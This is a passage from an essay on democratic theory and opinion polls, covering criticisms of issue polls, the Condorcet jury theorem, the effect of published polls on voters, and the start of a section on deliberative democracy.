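Lindsay Rogers, a political scientist at Columbia University, answered Gallup and Rae in *The Pollsters* (1949). The New York Review of Books quotes his gibe that Gallup, instead of feeling the pulse of democracy, "listens to its baby talk". Rogers doubted that anyone could measure public opinion at all. Hot Air's *The political scientist who warned us about polls* (2020) summarises his view that opinion is too unformed to measure as we measure distance or mass.

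Better polling methods might have answered that complaint, but Rogers also thought that legislators should not take instructions even from a perfect poll. As Lepore explains, he believed that a legislator who followed the polls when voting would neglect her constitutional duty, because representative government exists partly to protect minorities from majorities.

Rogers was drawing on Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that their wishes ought to have "great weight" with their member of parliament. But Burke said the member owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and would betray them if he gave up that judgment to please them (reprinted by the University of Chicago Press). Burke followed his own judgment when he voted. An editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol* records that by 1780 he had annoyed his constituents so much that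 he withdrew from the election there and accepted a safe seat from a patron.

According to the editorial commentary in Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings*, Burke's position assumes that politics is a matter of reason, so a representative with better information can be right where her constituents are wrong. If politics were only a matter of will, the electors' will should clearly prevail. Burke treated opinions as judgements, whereas Gallup treated them as preferences. If they are preferences, a councillor who overrides 24,000 of them because hers is different gives her own more weight than all the others combined.

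An aggregative theorist can still let the councillor use her own judgment. Residents want dry houses at a tolerable cost, and the councillor, who has read the engineers' reports, may know better than they do which scheme will provide them, in which case she can serve residents' aims by ignoring their poll answers. But hardly any policy is purely a means. The wall would also block the view from the riverside, and the councillor has no special knowledge of how much people mind that. The Wilson Quarterly raises an awkward question for followers of Burke: if the public is too ill informed to consult through surveys, why consult it through elections? They could reply that a politician's record is easier to judge than a drainage plan. That is probably true, but voters often know little about the record either.

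The philosopher Michael Zenz thinks that a representative should weigh public opinion against her own view of the common good. In *Public Opinion, Political Representation, and Democratic Choice* (2015), he shows that she can't do this with rankings alone. Suppose the councillor knows only that the public ranks the channel above the wall, while she ranks the wall above the channel. If she gives public opinion 40% of the weight, she will always follow her own view, and if she gives it 60%, she will always follow the public's. She also has to know how strongly the public prefers the channel and how strongly she prefers the wall. Ordinary polls count how many people favour an option but seldom measure how strongly they favour it.

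Polls that don't measure how strongly people feel can embarrass politicians. Norton-Smith (1994), in *Can the Increasing Use of Public Opinion Polling be Justified?*, gives the example of President George H. W. Bush, who campaigned in 1990 for a constitutional amendment against flag burning. Polls had shown wide support for the amendment but had not shown that few people felt strongly about it.

Elections and polls can conflict, so even a representative who wants to obey the public may not know which to follow. When the US Congress passed a major health insurance law in 2010, the Democrats had recently won an election on a platform of similar reforms, but polls showed a majority against the bill. For such conflicts, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2013) suggested that leaders should know where the public stands and explain their reasons when they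 depart from its view. Burke could have accepted that rule, and it gives issue polls a use even if leaders don't treat them as orders.

### Bourdieu's three assumptions

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attacked issue polls in his 1972 lecture "Public opinion does not exist". He accepted that people have opinions, but denied that a figure such as "60% of the French favour the reform" describes anything real, because pollsters reach it by assuming that everyone has an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that everyone agrees on which questions to ask. Baderin (2013), in *Political Theory, Public Opinion and Real Politics*, reads this as mainly a moral criticism. Bourdieu thought that polls serve elites by giving the false impression that everyone's opinion counts equally. But the three assumptions are also partly factual, and researchers have tested them.

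### Answers without opinions

People will offer opinions on things that don't exist. When researchers asked residents of Cincinnati whether to repeal a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act", a third gave an answer. Norton-Smith reports that 10% still did so when the interviewer used a question to screen out people without an opinion. In a later version, more than half of respondents took a side after hearing that either President Clinton or the Republicans wanted to repeal the act. A party's position is a reasonable clue to whether one would like a law, so these answers weren't quite random. But a government couldn't treat them as a mandate, because there was no act to repeal.

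The political scientist Philip Converse found a similar problem with real issues. He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two, but the differences were about the same. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views and the rest answered as if at random. Baderin quotes his verdict that much of the electorate lacks "meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians had fought over for years.

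Changes in people's answers may come partly from the questions. Christopher Achen pointed out in 1975 that answers to a vague question vary even if people's views are stable, because people interpret it slightly differently each time. When he corrected for this, opinions looked much steadier.

John Zaller offered an explanation between these two in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought that most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. A resident with many views about the wall but no settled ranking of them may support it on Monday, when she is thinking about her wet kitchen, and oppose it on Thursday, when her tax bill has arrived.

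Experiments on question order fit this account. In 1980, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that 55% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States when interviewers asked about that first. The figure was 75% when interviewers first asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters, presumably because that question made people think about fairness.

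If Zaller is right, the aggregative theorist has a new difficulty. A bandwagon effect changes an existing preference, so she has to choose between the earlier preference and the later one. But the resident with the wet kitchen had no earlier ranking of the schemes. The interviewer's question helped to produce one, which contradicts the theorist's assumption that preferences form outside the procedure. She could count considerations instead, but no voting rule takes considerations as inputs.

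### Whose opinions count

An aggregative theorist would accept the second assumption Bourdieu criticized, that all opinions are worth the same, if it means that they deserve equal weight. Bourdieu's objection was that they don't have equal force. The sociologist Herbert Blumer argued similarly in 1948 that real public opinion forms through groups with unequal influence, and that pollsters who count isolated individuals equally miss how society works. This describes lobbying fairly well, but it is a weak objection to polls, because Verba valued them because they exclude that unequal influence.

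However, equal weight does little for people who are left out of the count. Bourdieu observed that women and less educated people were more likely to give no opinion on political questions, and that pollsters often left such answers out of their percentages. In *Silent Voices* (2004), Adam Berinsky estimated how Americans who said "don't know" would have answered, based on the answers of similar people who gave an opinion.

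People who gave no opinion on racial integration in schools leaned towards opposing it. Some apparently said "don't know" rather than express a view that the interviewer might find shameful, so polls overstated support for integration. On welfare, the people who gave no opinion tended to be poorer and less educated, and they leaned towards more generous policies. Polls therefore understated support for redistribution by missing the views of people with the most to gain from it. These are estimates that assume people who gave no opinion resemble those who did. Norton-Smith lists other reasons for saying "don't know", such as real ambivalence and a wish to end the interview.

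The usual way to remove some of the noise from people who answer without having an opinion is to add a screening question that encourages them to say so. Berinsky's findings suggest a problem with this remedy. If poor people are less confident that their views qualify as opinions, the question will also exclude some poor people who do have views.

### Who picks the questions

Bourdieu noticed that French pollsters had often asked whether politics should enter secondary schools but rarely whether the curriculum should change. He thought the choice reflected the worries of officials after the student protests of 1968 more than those of parents or pupils. Similarly, a poll that asks only about the wall, the channel and relocation can't show that most residents would rather the council cleared the drains.

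The wording of a question matters as much as its topic. Kenneth Rasinski (1989) analysed experiments in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, in which interviewers put different versions of questions about public spending to randomly chosen parts of the sample. Far more people said the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". More also favoured spending on "solving the problems of the big cities" than on "assistance to big cities". In a 1992 New York Times poll, according to the Wilson Quarterly, 23% wanted more spending on welfare and nearly two-thirds wanted more on assistance to the poor.

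"Welfare" may make people think of a particular programme and the people they imagine using it, while "assistance to the poor" describes an aim that few would reject. Neither figure is the true one, and a government could read this poll as a mandate for either cutting the budget or raising it.

Baderin cites research in which describing the same choice in different words had less effect, or none, when people had strong views, a personal stake, or a party's position to guide them. Polls are therefore more trustworthy on questions that people have already argued about than on obscure ones, where a government might most want advice.

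### Whether errors cancel out

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave the main reply to these findings in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once in the same words over about fifty years. For 58% of the questions, opinion never shifted by as much as six percentage points. Where it did, the changes usually made sense as responses to events. Page and Shapiro argued that individuals may waver from day to day, but their errors are in all directions and cancel out in the average.

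Suppose that 30% of the town have firm views, of whom 70% favour the channel and 30% the wall, and that everyone else answers by tossing a coin. The share for the channel is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56

The option that leads in the poll is the one that most people with a view prefer, though its lead is 12 points in the poll and 40 points among those people. The result will be much the same next month, even if half of the people who answer at random change their answers.

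Errors don't cancel if they tend to go in the same direction. If the question mentions the cost of the channel but not the cost of the wall, perhaps only 40% of the people without firm views will pick the channel. Its share is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 49%, and the wall leads. This result is as stable as the other one, because the wording produces the same bias every time. Page and Shapiro had to compare identical wordings to measure change, so the stability they found rules out random noise but not a constant bias. Their evidence that opinion responds sensibly to events is more persuasive, since random answers couldn't produce that pattern.

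A stable average also fits Verba's ideal less well than it appears to. In the example, the 30% with firm views decide the result, and the other 70% only dilute it. This is harmless if the 70% don't care about the question, but if they are ambivalent, as Zaller supposed, the poll includes them without measuring what they want.

### Questions without a price

Robert Weissberg accepts that polls can measure what people would like. In *Why Policymakers Should Ignore Public Opinion Polls* (2001), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that this does not help someone who has to govern. He distinguishes policy choices from wishes, such as a world without pollution, and from preferences, which are at least achievable. To make a policy choice, he argues, a person must know the costs, the risks and what she must give up.

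Questions about spending "more" or "less" are a good example. In 1996 the US government spent about $337 billion on health care. Weissberg imagines a woman who believes the figure is $100 billion and wants to triple it, and a man who believes it is $1 trillion and wants to halve it. She tells the pollster "increase" and he says "reduce", yet the $300 billion she wants would be a cut and the $500 billion he wants would be a large rise.

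Mentioning a policy's drawbacks can change poll answers. In a 1999 ABC News poll, 57% of Americans favoured sending troops to Kosovo if the air campaign there failed. The share fell to 44% when the question mentioned "some casualties" and to 26% when it mentioned a thousand. The poll supports Weissberg's point that answers depend on drawbacks, but it also shows that pollsters can ask about them. He replies that rival groups would each commission polls with their own estimates of the risk, and that respondents would hang up before they had heard the details. James Fishkin's deliberative poll is meant to address that difficulty by giving a sample of people time and balanced material before asking their opinion.

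Weissberg suspects that poll respondents want benefits without costs. Majorities can appear to want this even if no individual does. Suppose the council can pay for a flood scheme only by raising taxes or cutting other services, and the town divides into three equal groups.

| Group | Build the scheme? | Raise taxes? | Cut services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cutters | Yes | No | Yes |
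| Opponents | No | No | No |

Each group's answers are consistent, but two-thirds of the town want the scheme, two-thirds oppose higher taxes and two-thirds oppose cuts. A councillor who followed all three polls would have to build the scheme with no money. Pollsters could avoid this by asking about complete packages, though that would bring back the bundling that Ostrogorski's paradox exposes in elections.

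An elected council can resolve this by bargaining. Members who prefer tax rises and members who prefer spending cuts might agree to pay half the cost from each source. Weissberg is right that a poll of separate first choices can't produce such a deal, and this is a better argument for representatives than the public's ignorance, because it would apply even if every voter were an expert. But councillors would bargain better if they knew which packages each group could tolerate, and pollsters could ask about that.

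### Reasons to take notice

Whether a government should take notice of an unstable opinion depends on why it wanted to know what the public thinks. Baderin examines four reasons for political theorists who propose principles of justice to take public opinion into account, and these reasons apply fairly well to governments too.

- Opinion can be evidence. People know things about their own lives that experts don't, such as which streets flood first.
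- Opinion limits what is feasible, since a policy that most people detest may not survive the next election.
- Heeding opinion may be more democratic than ignoring it.
- Opinion may determine what justice is, so that a distribution is just because people think it so.

Baderin defends using public opinion as evidence and accepts the argument from feasibility in principle, although she warns that opinion affects policy in complicated ways. She rejects the view that public opinion determines what is just, because a theorist who held it would struggle to criticise prevailing attitudes. She also denies that theorists become more democratic by adjusting their principles to match the polls.

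Governments have reason to study even shallow opinions when judging whether a policy is feasible, because a politician can lose office over them. Gallup's case needed the democratic reason, which unstable answers weaken most. That reason is strongest when people have direct experience of an issue and have had time to discuss it, and when the result stays the same if pollsters change the wording. A poll on the flood scheme might well meet these conditions after thirty years of flooded kitchens, but one on the fictitious "Public Affairs Act" never could. Orr and Levy worry that election predictions drown out debate, but they accept issue polls. An aggregative theorist can accept them too if she treats each one as a measurement that may have failed.

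Calling the result a mandate is a further step. Baderin distinguishes honouring people's decisions from tracking their preferences. A voter knows that she is helping to decide something, whereas a resident who tells an interviewer that she likes the channel has decided nothing, and might have thought harder if she had known that the council would start digging. An accurate poll is as good as a referendum, and much cheaper, if all that matters is getting people what they want. But if equal votes matter because they give people an equal share in making the decision, the 39,000 residents whom nobody telephoned have had no share in it, however well the sample represents them.

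## Epistemic theory: whether polls inform voters or make them err together

An epistemic democrat would instead ask whether the 1,000 residents whom the pollsters did telephone were right. For her, a published poll is good if it makes the town more likely to pick the best flood scheme. The poll might spread what residents know about the river, or it might lead everyone into the same mistake. To tell which, she first needs a standard for calling a scheme the best.

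### What makes a decision correct

Some public decisions have a correct answer that an expert can find. Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* discusses Fabienne Peter's example of a town considering a new bridge, where the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer can work that out, so the town should ask the engineer instead of voting. Peter thinks this exposes a dilemma for epistemic theory. If someone knows the correct decision, the town should follow that person, and if nobody does, nobody can show that voting tends to find it.

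The flood vote is a harder case than the bridge. An engineer can estimate how often the river would rise above the wall, but she can't calculate how much the town should spend, or whether keeping some residents' kitchens dry justifies spoiling the view for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes empirical facts from normative ones, such as what is fair, and many political decisions depend on both. An epistemic theory requires these facts to hold independently of how the town discusses and votes on the question. In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), the political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann suggest calling a decision correct if it is the best of the options on the agenda, so it needn't be the best conceivable scheme.

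Philosophers disagree about whether normative facts exist and what they would be like. Goodin and Spiekermann think their theory could work on any of three accounts. Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. Conventionalists hold that a society's conventions determine what is right in it. Majoritarians hold that what is right in a society depends on the values of most of its members.

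In *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, Schamberger (2021) argues that all three accounts cause trouble. If realism is true, we have little reason to assume that people detect moral facts more often than they miss them. If conventions or majority values settle the matter, we can't expect voters to be both competent and sincere. Suppose most residents value the landscape more than low taxes. By the majoritarian standard, a resident who values low taxes more may have to vote against her own convictions to vote correctly. By the same standard, an accurate poll of residents' values would come close to proving what the town ought to do, and it isn't clear why the town would still need to vote.

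What a voter can learn from a poll also depends on whether the same answer is correct for everyone. In *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, Ahissar calls a truth universal if the same answer is correct for every voter, as when jurors decide whether a defendant is guilty, and relative if the correct vote differs between voters, for example because each is judging what serves her own interests. If residents are judging which scheme is safest for the town, 60% support for the wall is evidence for every reader. But if each is judging which scheme is best for her own street, it is evidence only for readers whose streets resemble the respondents'.

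People who disagree about justice will also disagree about how often democracies achieve it, so it is hard to show that democracies are reliable. Hannon suggests checking how they perform on less controversial questions and extrapolating from there, or asking whether their decisions improve on the existing situation. For example, residents who disagree about what is fair can still agree on whether their kitchens stayed dry through a wet winter.

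### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that an odd number n of voters choose between two options, and that each votes for the correct one with probability p. The probability that the majority is correct is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. That probability is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%, so the group already does a little better than any of its members.

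Larger electorates do much better. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the majority is right about 73.7% of the time among 1,001 voters, 97.7% among 10,001 and 99.997% among 40,001. (The entry on democracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97% for 10,000 voters, but the formula doesn't yield that figure until there are more than 29,000.)

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

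- Competence: each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Sincerity: each voter votes for the option she believes to be correct.
- Independence: given the truth, one voter's being right or wrong doesn't change the chance that another is right.

If voters fall just short of the competence requirement and are right 49% of the time, a majority among 10,001 is right only about 2.3% of the time. Goodin and Spiekermann doubt that people in general could do worse than chance, since someone who knows nothing votes at random and any information should help. Schamberger replies, citing Estlund, that a widespread prejudice such as racism could push voters in the same wrong direction. Election results can't settle the dispute, because a 55% win for the wall in a large vote means that the average voter was right about 55% of the time if the wall is the better scheme and about 45% of the time if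 it isn't.

Later versions of the theorem require only that voters be competent on average. List and Goodin also extended the result to plurality votes with three or more options, where each voter need only be more likely to choose the best option than any other single option. In a three-way flood vote, a 36% chance of choosing the best scheme would be enough if the chance of choosing each of the others was 32%.

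David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that people may vote against their own judgment even when they all want the correct result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with nine jurors. A juror who believes that the defendant is guilty may reason that her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four. In that case four competent people disagree with her, so guilt is less likely than she thought, and she votes to acquit. If everyone reasoned this way, the jury would acquit a defendant whom all nine believed guilty. The reasoning assumes that the other jurors vote sincerely, so it can't be right for all of them at once. It probably has little effect in a large electorate, because the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to be honest is enough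 to make people vote sincerely.

Independence is the assumption that published polls threaten most directly, but it is doubtful even without them.

### Voters who share the same evidence

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another in the polling booth, but it doesn't make their votes independent. If the council's engineer has underestimated the river, everyone who relied on her report is likely to make the same mistake. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually base their verdicts on one shared body of evidence. More jurors then add interpretations of that evidence but no new evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem for voters in this position and concluded that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

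Suppose that in 80% of decisions like the flood vote the evidence points the right way, and each voter is then right 60% of the time. In the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 40% of the time. The majority in a town of 40,001 voters would then be right only about 80% of the time, because it would be wrong whenever the evidence was misleading. Putting the average voter's overall accuracy of 56% into Condorcet's formula would wrongly suggest that the majority was almost certain to be right.

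Condorcet's conclusion depends on voters being competent and their errors being independent. Each assumption is plausible under some description of the decisions voters face, but the same description seldom makes both plausible. If we consider only decisions in which the evidence is the same, voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But in some of those decisions the evidence misleads, and voters are not competent in them.

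### Diversity, and Estlund's weaker claim

Hélène Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) makes a different epistemic argument, based on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that a random group of problem-solvers from a large pool typically outperforms a group of the pool's best individuals. The best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point, while a mixed group is more likely to include someone who can make further progress. Critics dispute both the theorem and Landemore's application of it to democracy. Even if she is right, a poll contributes little to this kind of problem-solving, because its readers learn how many residents want the channel but not how those residents looked at the problem.

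Estlund claims less for democracy than Condorcet or Landemore. He considers the jury theorem "too shaky a basis", and requires only a fair procedure that does better than chance and better than the other acceptable procedures. He grants that some people are more competent than others, but nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded from a government of experts could rightly object. A poll would have to do a great deal of harm to make an election no better than a coin toss. However, reasonable citizens could presumably also accept an election without published polls, and if that worked better, it would be preferable by his standard.

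### If everyone follows the poll

Suppose the town is choosing between the wall and the channel, and each of its 40,001 voters would be right 51% of the time on her own. If the newspaper publishes a poll of 1,001 of them and everybody then votes for whichever scheme is ahead, the judgments of the other 39,000 don't affect the result. The town is then right exactly when the poll is, which is about 73.7% of the time, instead of the 99.997% it would reach if everyone voted on her own judgment.

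No voter is foolish to follow the poll, since doing so raises her own chance of being right from 51% to 73.7%. But when they all follow it, the town loses what their independent judgements would have contributed. Someone who wants the town to be right should therefore sometimes vote on her own judgement, even though the poll is a better guide to the truth than she is.

A small share of voters copying a wrong poll can be enough to make the majority wrong. If a share r of voters copy the poll and the rest each choose correctly with probability p, the correct option gets about (1 − r) × p of the vote in a large electorate. It wins only if this is more than half, so r must be below 1 − 1/(2p). The table shows this limit for several levels of competence, p.

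| Each voter's chance of being right | Chance that a poll of 1,001 is right | Share of copiers at which voters can no longer correct a wrong poll |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 73.7% | 2.0% |
| 52% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| 55% | 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 60% | over 99.99% | 16.7% |

If voters are right 51% of the time, a wrong poll can decide the election even if only two in a hundred copy it. But the table also shows that if voters are right 55% of the time, a poll of 1,001 is hardly ever wrong, so the town loses almost nothing by following it. Copying does serious harm only when voters are barely better than a coin toss and otherwise independent. If voters err mainly because they share misleading evidence, the poll is about as likely to be right as the election. In the example where the evidence misleads one time in five, both are right about 80% of the time.

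These figures assume an unbiased sample whose members made up their own minds instead of copying last month's poll.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau had a similar concern in *The Social Contract* (1762). He wrote that if sufficiently informed citizens deliberated with "no communication among themselves", the general will would always emerge from their many small differences. He feared factions because their members vote alike, so there are in effect only as many votes as factions. A town where everyone followed one poll would have a single faction. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld read Rousseau as an informal forerunner of the jury theorem, though other scholars doubt this. Taken literally, his condition would exclude conversations and newspapers as well as polls, and it is hard to see how citizens would then become sufficiently informed.

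Theorists since then have asked how much voters can be influenced before the theorem stops applying. In one classic model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability, and the table treats the poll as such a leader. Schamberger notes that the theorem still applies if the leader's influence is limited. Goodin and Spiekermann use extensions of this kind, including ones for voters who take cues from others, to argue that real democracies often meet the theorem's conditions. Several leaders who make different mistakes are less dangerous than one, because their followers' errors can cancel out. An average of polls that every newspaper prints is more like a single leader. Whether the poll helps also depends on whom people would follow without it. It is a considerable improvement if the whole town would otherwise have copied a mayor who is right 51% of the time.

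### Experiments on social influence

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people can see one another's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some learned nothing about the other answers, some saw the average and some saw everyone's estimates.

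Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. The range of answers narrowed, so the truth was more often near its edge or outside it, but the students became more confident. If readers of polls react in the same way, a town's voters could become surer of their choice without learning anything.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found more encouraging results in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. Their online experiment had 1,360 participants, most of whom could revise their estimates after seeing those of the people they were connected to. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. People whose first guesses were accurate tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. When everyone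 was connected to one central person, the group moved towards that person's guess, which made the average more accurate only if the guess lay in the direction of the truth.

A poll with a random sample resembles the network of equals in that each respondent counts once. A famous commentator's guess about the election resembles the central person's guess. But participants in both experiments gave numerical estimates, whose errors can cancel out when averaged, whereas a voter who reads a poll can only keep her vote or change it. The voters who refuse to revise their views may also be the most partisan and not the best informed. If so, the mechanism that improved Becker and colleagues' groups could make an electorate's judgment worse.

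### Why more information need not do harm

A poll need not make voters less accurate if they all want the correct result, because they can ignore it. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) gives a general form of this argument. If voters share an aim, the voting plan that serves it best is best for each of them, so nobody has a reason to depart from it. Therefore, whenever sincere voting would make a large group reliable, rational voters have an equilibrium that is at least as reliable, even if it isn't sincere.

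Publishing a poll lets voters use new strategies, such as following the leader only if the lead is large, but they can still vote on their own judgement. The best strategy with the poll therefore can't be worse than the best strategy without it.

Voters may still settle on a bad plan. If everyone copies the poll, no single voter can change the result by returning to her own judgement, so copying is also an equilibrium. McLennan's argument shows that voters with a common aim can avoid being harmed by a poll, but not that they will. It also doesn't apply to voters whose aims conflict, since some of them may gain from a plan that makes the result less accurate.

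In the simplest case, all 40,001 residents are equally competent and independent, and all of them vote. They can then do no better than ignore the poll, because the count already pools everything they know, including what the 1,001 respondents know. A poll can improve the decision only if the count would leave out some of the available information, for instance because voters haven't made the effort to acquire it, don't know how to use it, or won't vote.

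### Polls that give voters a reason to learn

Anthony Downs pointed out that a voter in a large electorate has little reason to study the options, since her vote will almost certainly not decide the result. He called this rational ignorance. It weakens the case for large electorates based on Condorcet's theorem, because adding voters gives each of them less reason to become competent.

In *Elections with Opinion Polls*, Gomberg and Hoshino (2025) study whether polls can help voters choose the better of two options. All the voters in their model want that option to win, but learning about the options takes effort, and so does reading the poll. If the poll points to a one-sided race, voters don't learn more. If it points to a close race, they pay attention to which option is better, and this pushes some elections that would otherwise have been near-ties towards the better option. Large elections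 in the model tend to be close, yet the better option wins them well over half the time.

In this model, the size of the electorate does not affect how often voters choose correctly, because the benefit of having more voters exactly offsets each voter's weaker incentive to learn. In a large electorate that starts out about equally unsure between the options, a poll makes a correct choice more likely. The result also holds if some people always vote for the same side, as long as neither side's loyal supporters make up half of the electorate.

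Gomberg and Hoshino's result concerns elections in which voters learn something, but the model also allows for elections in which nobody does. The result also assumes that the poll matches the vote, which is most realistic if pollsters publish a series of polls and voters keep adjusting. The most doubtful assumption is that people study the options because they might cast the deciding vote, since few voters in large elections ever do. But the Swiss evidence that close polls raise turnout suggests that closeness does motivate people, whatever the reason, and some of them may study the options as well.

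### When the leader in a truthful poll should lose

A resident who knows nothing about flood defences may do best to abstain from a vote on them, even if she wants the town to choose well. Her vote matters only if the others are almost evenly divided, and then it could cancel the vote of someone who knows more. Economists call this the swing voter's curse. *Aggregating Information by Voting* finds that when a voter is better informed, she is more willing to vote and her peers are more willing to abstain, because they can leave the decision to her.

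In *Informational roles of pre‐election polls*, Jo (2023) adds a poll to the model in which Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer introduced this problem. With the poll, there is an equilibrium in which everyone answers truthfully and votes. The poll can make the election result better reflect what voters know, even though the candidate who leads in the poll may lose the election.

For example, suppose that, whatever they hear, 45 of 100 residents will support the wall and 35 will support the channel. The other 20 want whichever scheme is better, but only five of them know which that is. A truthful poll will show the wall ahead by 45 to 40 if the channel is better, and by 50 to 35 if the wall is better, with 15 undecided in either case.

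The wall leads the poll whichever option is better, but its lead would be larger than 45 to 40 if the wall were better. If the 15 undecided residents know roughly how many committed supporters each side has, they can infer that the five who know which is better have chosen the channel. If all 15 then vote for the channel, it wins by 55 to 45. If there had been no poll and they had stayed at home, the wall would have won by 45 to 40. The wall would also have won if they had seen the poll and simply voted for the leader.

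Voters who follow the leader also ignore the size of the lead, which affects how much they can learn from a poll. Suppose respondents are independent and each is right 51% of the time. A reader who began with no view should be only 51% confident that the leading scheme is better after a result of 501 to 500, but about 91% confident after 530 to 471. Voters who overreact to a narrow lead, as those in *Does Providing Polling Information Affect Citizens' Engagement and Vote Choices?* did, would miss this difference.

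### When no vote will follow

Polls can contribute most when the council alone will decide. Suppose a councillor is right 55% of the time and consults a poll of 1,001 residents who are each right just as often. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 99.9% of the time. Residents may also know things that she doesn't. The philosopher John Dewey argued that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problems are.

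But respondents who expect the council to act on their answers have a reason to exaggerate. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, study a policymaker who polls constituents with different information and ideologies before choosing a policy. They find that everyone may tell the truth in a small poll but not in a large one. Suppose the council sets its flood budget by the results. In a poll of five, if a resident who wants to spend slightly more than her neighbours exaggerates, she risks pushing the budget past the amount she wants. In a poll of 1,000, her answer hardly moves the budget, so she can exaggerate safely.

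A large poll can still give the policymaker all the information she needs when centrist constituents answer truthfully and extremists don't, provided she allows for the extremists' behaviour. Morgan and Stocken show that the usual statistics, which treat every answer as truthful, give a biased estimate and the wrong margin of error.

Voters face a similar temptation to misreport their preferences in election polls. The economists Burke and Taylor (2008), in *What's in a poll?*, find that respondents can be expected to answer honestly if the electorate is small and voting is almost no burden. If the electorate is large or voting is a burden, they gain by misleading one another about how the race stands. Jo's truthful equilibrium shows that honesty is possible in some elections, but it doesn't guarantee that voters in a real campaign will answer honestly.

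People may be more honest than these models imply. Respondents in Agranov and colleagues' laboratory elections seldom voted against the option they had named, even though each answer carried some weight in an electorate of nine. A respondent who is one of 1,000 would have to be unusually calculating to lie for such a small effect on the total. Dishonest answers are a greater danger when a campaign group tells its supporters how to respond, because their exaggerations then all go in the same direction.

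### Polls that prompt people to share what they know

A poll reports conclusions without the facts behind them, but the residents who are losing may respond by publishing their facts. The model of deliberation in *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) helps to show whether this would improve the decision. In the model, more of the available facts support the better option than the worse one. Each voter begins with the same number of facts, drawn at random, and favours the option that more of their facts support. After each round, everyone learns which option is ahead, much as they would from a poll. The voters who disagree with the majority then reveal all the facts they hold that support their own side, and everyone reconsiders.

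This can lead a group to choose the worse option. Suppose there are five facts in favour of the wall and four in favour of the channel, and three residents know three facts each. Two of them know two facts for the wall and one for the channel, so the wall leads by two votes to one. The third resident then reveals two facts for the channel that the others hadn't heard. The first two now each know three facts for the channel and two for the wall, so all three residents agree on the worse scheme, and no supporter of the wall is left to mention the remaining facts in its favour.

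In a very large group, the outcome depends on how much people know at the start. In an example with 100 facts, 60 support the better option, and each voter starts with an odd number of facts to avoid ties. The better option leads at first, and its opponents reveal all 40 facts that support their side.

| Facts each voter knows at the start | What almost certainly happens |
|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | Everyone switches to the worse option, and discussion ends |
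| 41 to 63 | The majority switches to the worse option, then back after the other side replies |
| 69 or more | The majority stays with the better option |

Bauer and Haret suspect the lowest range is the most realistic, since few voters know 40% of the relevant facts about anything. In that range, the group would have done better to vote before anyone spoke. But they find that even poorly informed groups often do well if the facts favouring the better option are somewhat harder to find. The better option's supporters then begin as a minority, so they are the ones who speak up.

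A poll that prompts the losing side to argue is therefore most useful if it is published long enough before the vote for the other side to answer. The model also assumes that people believe every fact they hear and that residents who learn they are losing will speak up. Some may instead decide that arguing is pointless, and then the poll would keep what they know out of the discussion.

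## Deliberative theory and the deliberative poll

Residents who publish what they know after a discouraging poll may help the town find the better flood scheme. A deliberative theorist would want them to speak even if they had no new facts, because they have reasons that their neighbours ought to hear and answer. In her view, a town can't settle what to do about its river by counting votes alone, however well informed the voters are.

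### Reasons among equals

Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, describes an ideal procedure for real institutions to imitate. The participants are free, bound only by the results of the discussion and the conditions that make it possible. They must give reasons for their proposals, and those reasons decide which proposals succeed. They are equal, in that anyone may propose, criticise or support a measure, and wealth and position give nobody extra influence. They aim for a consensus based on reasons that all of them can accept, but if they don't reach one, they vote under some form of majority rule.

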